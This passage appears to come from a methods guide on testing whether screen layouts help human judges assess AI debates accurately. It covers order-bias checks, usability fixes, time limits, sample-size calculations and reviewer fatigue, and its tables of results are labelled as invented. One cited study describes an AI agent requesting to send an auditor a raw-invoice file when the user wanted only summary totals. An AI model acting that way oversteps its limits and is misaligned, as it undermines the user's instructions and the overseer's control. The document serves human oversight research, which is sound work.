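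### Checking a screen by swapping sides

A designer can find out whether an arrangement favours one side by moving the sides and keeping the words the same. For the hospital example, the check has four steps:

1. Edit both cases to about the same length, say 60 words, with one quotation each. Put both in the same order, with what happened first and what it implies second.
2. Make two versions of the screen, one with the AI's case first (or on the left) and one with the opponent's case there.
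3. Show each judge one version, chosen at random.
4. Compare how many judges accept the claim that the programme cut admissions.

The designer should repeat the check on a case where the claim is true. For example, the comparison group might have fallen only from 118 to 117, so the opponent could raise only a minor objection, such as that the report covers a single year. The table gives invented results for 100 judges per version.

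| Case | Accept the claim, AI's case first | Accept the claim, opponent's case first |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group fell from 118 to 89 (claim unsupported) | 52 | 36 |
| Comparison group fell from 118 to 117 (claim supported) | 84 | 68 |

Going first gives either side a 16-point advantage. When the opponent goes first, judges' accuracy rises from 48% to 64% on the unsupported claim but falls from 84% to 68% on the supported one. Accuracy over both claims is 66% with either order. Someone who tested only the unsupported claim might adopt the opponent-first order as an improvement.

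If the sides can't be made equal in length, the designer can check the effect of length in the same way, by making the AI's case longer in one version and the opponent's longer in the other without adding evidence. If the verdicts differ between versions, the designer can look for the cause, such as judges deciding before they have read the second case, then change the screen and run the check again. Removing the difference doesn't guarantee good verdicts. If 44 out of 100 judges accepted the unsupported claim in both versions, the screen would favour neither side, but 44% of the verdicts on that claim would still be wrong.

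## Testing whether a layout improves accuracy

No debate trial has isolated the effect of layout, so a designer who wants to know whether judges are more accurate with columns than with tabs will have to run one. Oversight procedures also depend on stability, meaning that small changes in the input should not drastically change the verdict. In its research agenda, AISI asks for experiments on how small changes affect human judges, and it knows of no earlier work on this question. The agenda doesn't mention layout, but rearranging the same words on a screen is a very small change, so a layout trial would be one such experiment.

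The closest model for such a test comes from a related task, approving an AI agent's actions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 20 people a log of the agent's steps in time order and another 20 the same facts organised around the action awaiting approval. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, and the agent asks to send a file it built from the raw invoices.

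People approved 39 of 120 unsafe requests with the log and 29 of 120 with the reorganised screen. After adjustment, the approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the screen, but the 95% range ran from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so the screen may have made no difference. The screen also included a sentence stating what the file contained and where it would go, which left readers less to work out themselves. A test of layout alone would have to keep the wording the same and include many more people.

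### The design

1. Prepare 40 finished debates with known answers, each containing a claim, quotations and rebuttals. Make the AI's claim correct in half of them.
2. Build two screens from the same text, one with the two sides in columns and one with each side under its own tab.
3. Write an integration question and a focused question for every debate.
4. Assign each judge to one layout at random. Ask 20 integration questions and 20 focused ones, with one question per debate, and exchange the two sets of debates for half the judges.
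5. Give half the judges in each layout a time limit.
6. Before collecting any data, name accuracy on the integration questions as the main result.

The judges can't question the debaters, because different judges would then read different text. The software should also swap which side comes first for half the judges.

Each tab should be as wide as one column and use the same type size, with the question visible on both screens. Otherwise, judges might be more accurate with tabs because the text is easier to read. Judges should use similar monitors, and the debates should be short enough for both columns to fit without scrolling.

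The integration question for the hospital debate is whether the programme cut admissions. A focused question might be whether the final number of admissions in the AI's quotation is 90. The experimenter can replace 90 with 95 in the question for half the judges, which changes the correct answer without changing the debate.

The cockpit research predicts that the columns will help only with the integration questions. A fair test of this needs focused questions that are not too easy. If judges get 98% of them right with tabs, columns can raise accuracy by at most two percentage points, and the results will seem to confirm the prediction whether or not it is true. Researchers can use a pilot study to adjust the difficulty of both kinds of question until judges get about 70% right with tabs.

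### Removing usability faults first

In a comparison of layouts, one can do worse because its screen is badly built, not because of how it arranges the evidence. Mertsiotaki, Hofmann and colleagues found several such faults when they watched 20 people at the Fraunhofer research organisation rate AI-written text (*Designing Usable Interfaces for Human Evaluation of LLM-Generated Texts*). Definitions of the rating criteria appeared only when people held the pointer over a small icon, and clicking the icon sent them to the top of the page. All five people who used one version complained about scrolling back to the text for each question.

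The researchers redesigned that version. They put the original and AI-written texts side by side in a panel that stayed in view, combined the rating scales into one table, and replaced the pop-up definitions with expandable ones. They also added an introductory page and changed the instructions for written comments. Five new people tried it, and none complained about the visibility of the texts. But two still had trouble finding the definitions, and one had trouble answering when the rating scale's labels scrolled out of view.

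People took 16 minutes longer with the new version, largely because they wrote more. Agreement between raters rose from 0.965 to 0.975 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Mertsiotaki and colleagues take this as support for better accuracy, but the texts had no known correct ratings, and people can agree on a wrong one. The study had five people per version and changed many things at once, so it is useful as a list of faults to look for but provides little evidence about the effect of putting texts side by side.

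Before a layout trial, the experimenter should watch about five people use each screen and fix any problems they run into. Tabs should open immediately and return readers to the line they left. If the tabs jump to the top instead, judges may be more accurate with columns only because the tabs were badly built.

### Adding a time limit

Experimenters can use a time limit to test whether slow access to the evidence lowers judges' accuracy. They can time judges in a pilot without a limit, then set one limit for both layouts that makes some judges hurry. In *HANSEL* (2026), a study of people checking the work of AI web agents, participants had five minutes per task.

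The experimenter also has to decide what happens when time runs out. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people had ten minutes to check whether each court case met a list of requirements, and the software marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied. If a layout trial used a similar rule, judges slowed down by tabs would seem to trust the AI more, even though they had only run out of time. A better rule would be to hide the debate at the time limit, give judges a few seconds to answer, and record who reached the limit.

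### What to record

For each question, the software should record the answer, the time taken and the judge's confidence. *JudgmentLens* (2026), which compares a structured display of 14-page court judgments with an ordinary PDF reader, reports time and comprehension separately. People finished faster with the structured display, but the paper does not claim that they understood the judgments better or equally well. Failing to find a difference is not enough to show that two screens are equally good.

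Researchers can compare judges' confidence with their accuracy by asking them for the probability that each answer is right. If judges average 85% confidence and 70% accuracy, they are overconfident by 15 points. A layout that raises their confidence to 90% without changing their accuracy increases that gap to 20 points.

Look-backs are harder to compare between layouts. Software can count how often a judge reopens a tab, but a judge with two columns looks back without clicking. Eye tracking for a small group in each layout would give comparable counts. Blurring each column until the pointer reaches it would also let software count look-backs, but it would add the kind of effort that the columns are supposed to remove.

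The experimenter should also report accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. In Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, people answered questions on which an AI had low confidence, with or without seeing its two most likely answers. Seeing these answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and could have been due to chance.

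A layout could even help in one situation and hurt in the other. The invented results below cover 1,000 judgments with each layout, in a setting where the AI is right 75% of the time.

| | Correct with separate views | Correct side by side |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (750 judgments) | 600 (80%) | 630 (84%) |
| AI wrong (250 judgments) | 150 (60%) | 120 (48%) |
| All 1,000 | 750 (75%) | 750 (75%) |

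Average accuracy was the same, but judges using the side-by-side layout accepted 30 more correct claims and 30 more wrong ones. They were more likely to agree with the AI but no better at telling when it was right.

As with the AI's explanations, the average effect depends on how often the AI is right. Using equal numbers of right and wrong claims provides enough errors to study. The designer can then reweight the results for right and wrong claims to match how often the AI is right in real use.

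### How many judgments the trial needs

The number of judgments a test needs depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. Suppose judges are right 70% of the time with separate views, and the designer would adopt columns if they raised this to 75%. Earlier debate trials suggest that layout could reduce the error rate by at most about 3 to 6 percentage points in short debates, so a 5-point improvement is an optimistic target.

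The calculation needs two more choices. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of declaring a difference when none exists. Having 80% power means having an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give the values that correspond to these choices, 1.96 and 0.842, and a formula for the number of judgments per group:

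n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.70, p₂ is 0.75, and p̄ is their average, 0.725. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance.

1. The part for the 5% level is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.725 × 0.275), or about 1.238.
2. The part for 80% power is 0.842 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.531.
3. They add up to 1.769, which gives about 3.13 when squared.
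4. The improvement is 0.05, which gives 0.0025 when squared.
5. Dividing 3.13 by 0.0025 gives about 1,250 judgments per layout.

This assumes that every judgment is independent, as if each came from a different person. But a careful judge will tend to get many questions right and a careless one will tend to get many wrong, so 20 judgments from one person provide less information than 20 from different people. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* gives the usual correction, the design effect:

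design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

Here, m is the number of judgments per person, and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. With 20 integration questions per person and a correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.95. The trial therefore needs 1,250 × 1.95 ≈ 2,440 judgments per layout. At 20 judgments each, that takes 122 people per layout, or 244 in all. If 10% might drop out, the experimenter should recruit 136 per layout.

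| Improvement from 70% | Independent judgments per layout | Judgments per layout at 20 per person | People per layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 3,550 | 6,930 | 347 |
| 5 points | 1,250 | 2,440 | 122 |
| 10 points | 293 | 572 | 29 |

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption that a pilot should check. Most correlations in the educational guide's field are between 0 and 0.20, and at 0.20 the trial would need about 300 people per layout to detect a 5-point improvement. Asking each person more questions is a poor substitute for recruiting more people. At a correlation of 0.05, 20 judgments from one person provide about as much information as 10 independent ones, and 40 provide only about as much as 14.

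Judgments of the same debate also resemble each other, because some debates are harder. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of AI judges, results for the same item were more alike than results from the same model. Using the same debates with both layouts keeps differences in difficulty from favouring either. But columns may help with some debates more than others, so 40 debates show the general effect better than five. For designs too complex for a simple sample-size formula, Stevenson (2021) recommends simulation in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*. The experimenter can generate thousands of artificial trials with varying judges and debates, and count how often the planned analysis detects the improvement.

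These numbers are large by the standards of current research. Carro and colleagues calculated that their human trial needed at least 200 participants across ten groups, assuming a "medium" effect. On the scale they used, a medium effect between two groups with answers scored right or wrong is a gap of more than 20 percentage points, which is larger than most people would expect from a change in layout.

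Fewer judges would be needed if each one used both layouts. *JudgmentLens* did this and varied which case and which display came first. With 10 integration questions per layout, about 120 people in total could be enough to detect a 5-point improvement. But someone who learns from the columns to compare each claim with its rebuttal may keep doing so with tabs, which would hide some of the difference between the layouts. Assigning each judge to only one layout avoids this problem.

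### The cost of more comparisons

The cockpit prediction is that the effect of layout depends on the kind of question, which is called an interaction. If columns improve accuracy by 5 points on integration questions and by nothing on focused ones, the interaction is also 5 points, but its estimate is less certain because it uses four averages instead of two.

According to the research-methods blog Data Colada, showing that an effect disappears in a second condition takes at least twice as many people per group as showing the effect itself. If each person answered only one kind of question, the trial would need four groups of 244. Having everyone answer both kinds takes fewer people, because the experimenter can compare each person's two scores. The trial would then need about 120 people per layout if people who are good at one kind are equally good at the other, or about 244 if the two abilities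 are unrelated.

Detecting a smaller interaction requires more participants. If columns also improved accuracy on focused questions by 1.5 points, the interaction would shrink to 3.5 points and the required number of participants would double again. Comparing separate significance tests for the two question types doesn't remove this requirement. A significant gain on integration questions and a non-significant one on focused questions could come from effects of the same size, so the analysis has to test the difference directly.

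Testing judges both with and without a time limit also requires more people. Splitting 122 people per layout into 61 with a limit and 61 without leaves only a 51% chance of detecting a 5-point improvement under the limit. Four groups of 122 would restore the chance to 80% in each condition, but the chance of showing that the improvement disappears without a limit would still be only 51%. A designer who can't recruit 488 people should test the condition that real judges will face and leave the other for later.

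Testing whether a layout changes how often judges catch the AI's errors also takes more people. If each person judges 10 wrong claims, 122 people per layout give about a 63% chance of detecting a 5-point change. An 80% chance requires about 180 people per layout.

### What a short trial misses

Even a large trial may last only two hours per person. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor had to comment on at least five conversations a week. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. One eventually no longer wanted to read the conversations.

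In week 9, the researchers introduced six changes, including a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing them with other tutors. The tutors valued both but still doubted that their reviews mattered. They used the new version for only about three weeks, and the study didn't measure the accuracy of their reviews, so it can't show whether boredom led to mistakes or whether the changes prevented any.

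The study does identify problems that a short trial would miss. A judge who opens both tabs for every debate on the first day may stop bothering after two months, which would make columns more useful over time. Judges might also get used to the columns and start skimming them. Practice can also remove a benefit that newcomers get from a screen, as happened in the Google DeepMind fact-checking experiments.

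To find out, a designer could keep both layouts in use for three months and mix debates with known answers into the ordinary work. Comparing accuracy in the first and last weeks would show whether the difference between layouts grows or shrinks. Wrong claims should be about as rare as in real use, because AISI warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine. Each judge would then see few wrong claims, so measuring how often judges catch them would take many judges or a long time.

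### Results for and against columns

The designer should decide how to interpret the results before seeing them. With 122 people per layout, the 95% range around the difference in accuracy on integration questions extends about 3.5 points either way.

| Result with columns, compared with tabs | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 5 points more accurate on integration questions (range 1.5 to 8.5), with no loss when the AI is wrong | Evidence for columns |
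| The same gain on integration questions, and a clearly smaller one on focused questions | Evidence for columns and for the cockpit explanation |
| Similar gains on both kinds of question | Evidence for columns, but perhaps because the tabs were awkward or judges left some unopened |
| No difference in accuracy (range −3.5 to 3.5) | Evidence against a 5-point gain, but a 3-point gain remains possible |
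| 3 points more accurate (range −0.5 to 6.5) | Undecided |
| Faster, with a range that rules out any loss of accuracy large enough to matter | A reason to use columns to save time |
| More accurate on average, but judges catch fewer of the AI's errors | Evidence against columns where missed errors are costly |
| More confident but no more accurate | Evidence against columns if judges were already overconfident |

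If the result is inconclusive, the experimenter shouldn't keep adding judges until the difference becomes significant, because repeated checking makes a false positive more likely. A new trial with a sample size fixed in advance avoids this. Detecting a 3-point improvement would take about 350 people per layout, and the designer may reasonably decide that an improvement of that size doesn't justify the trial.
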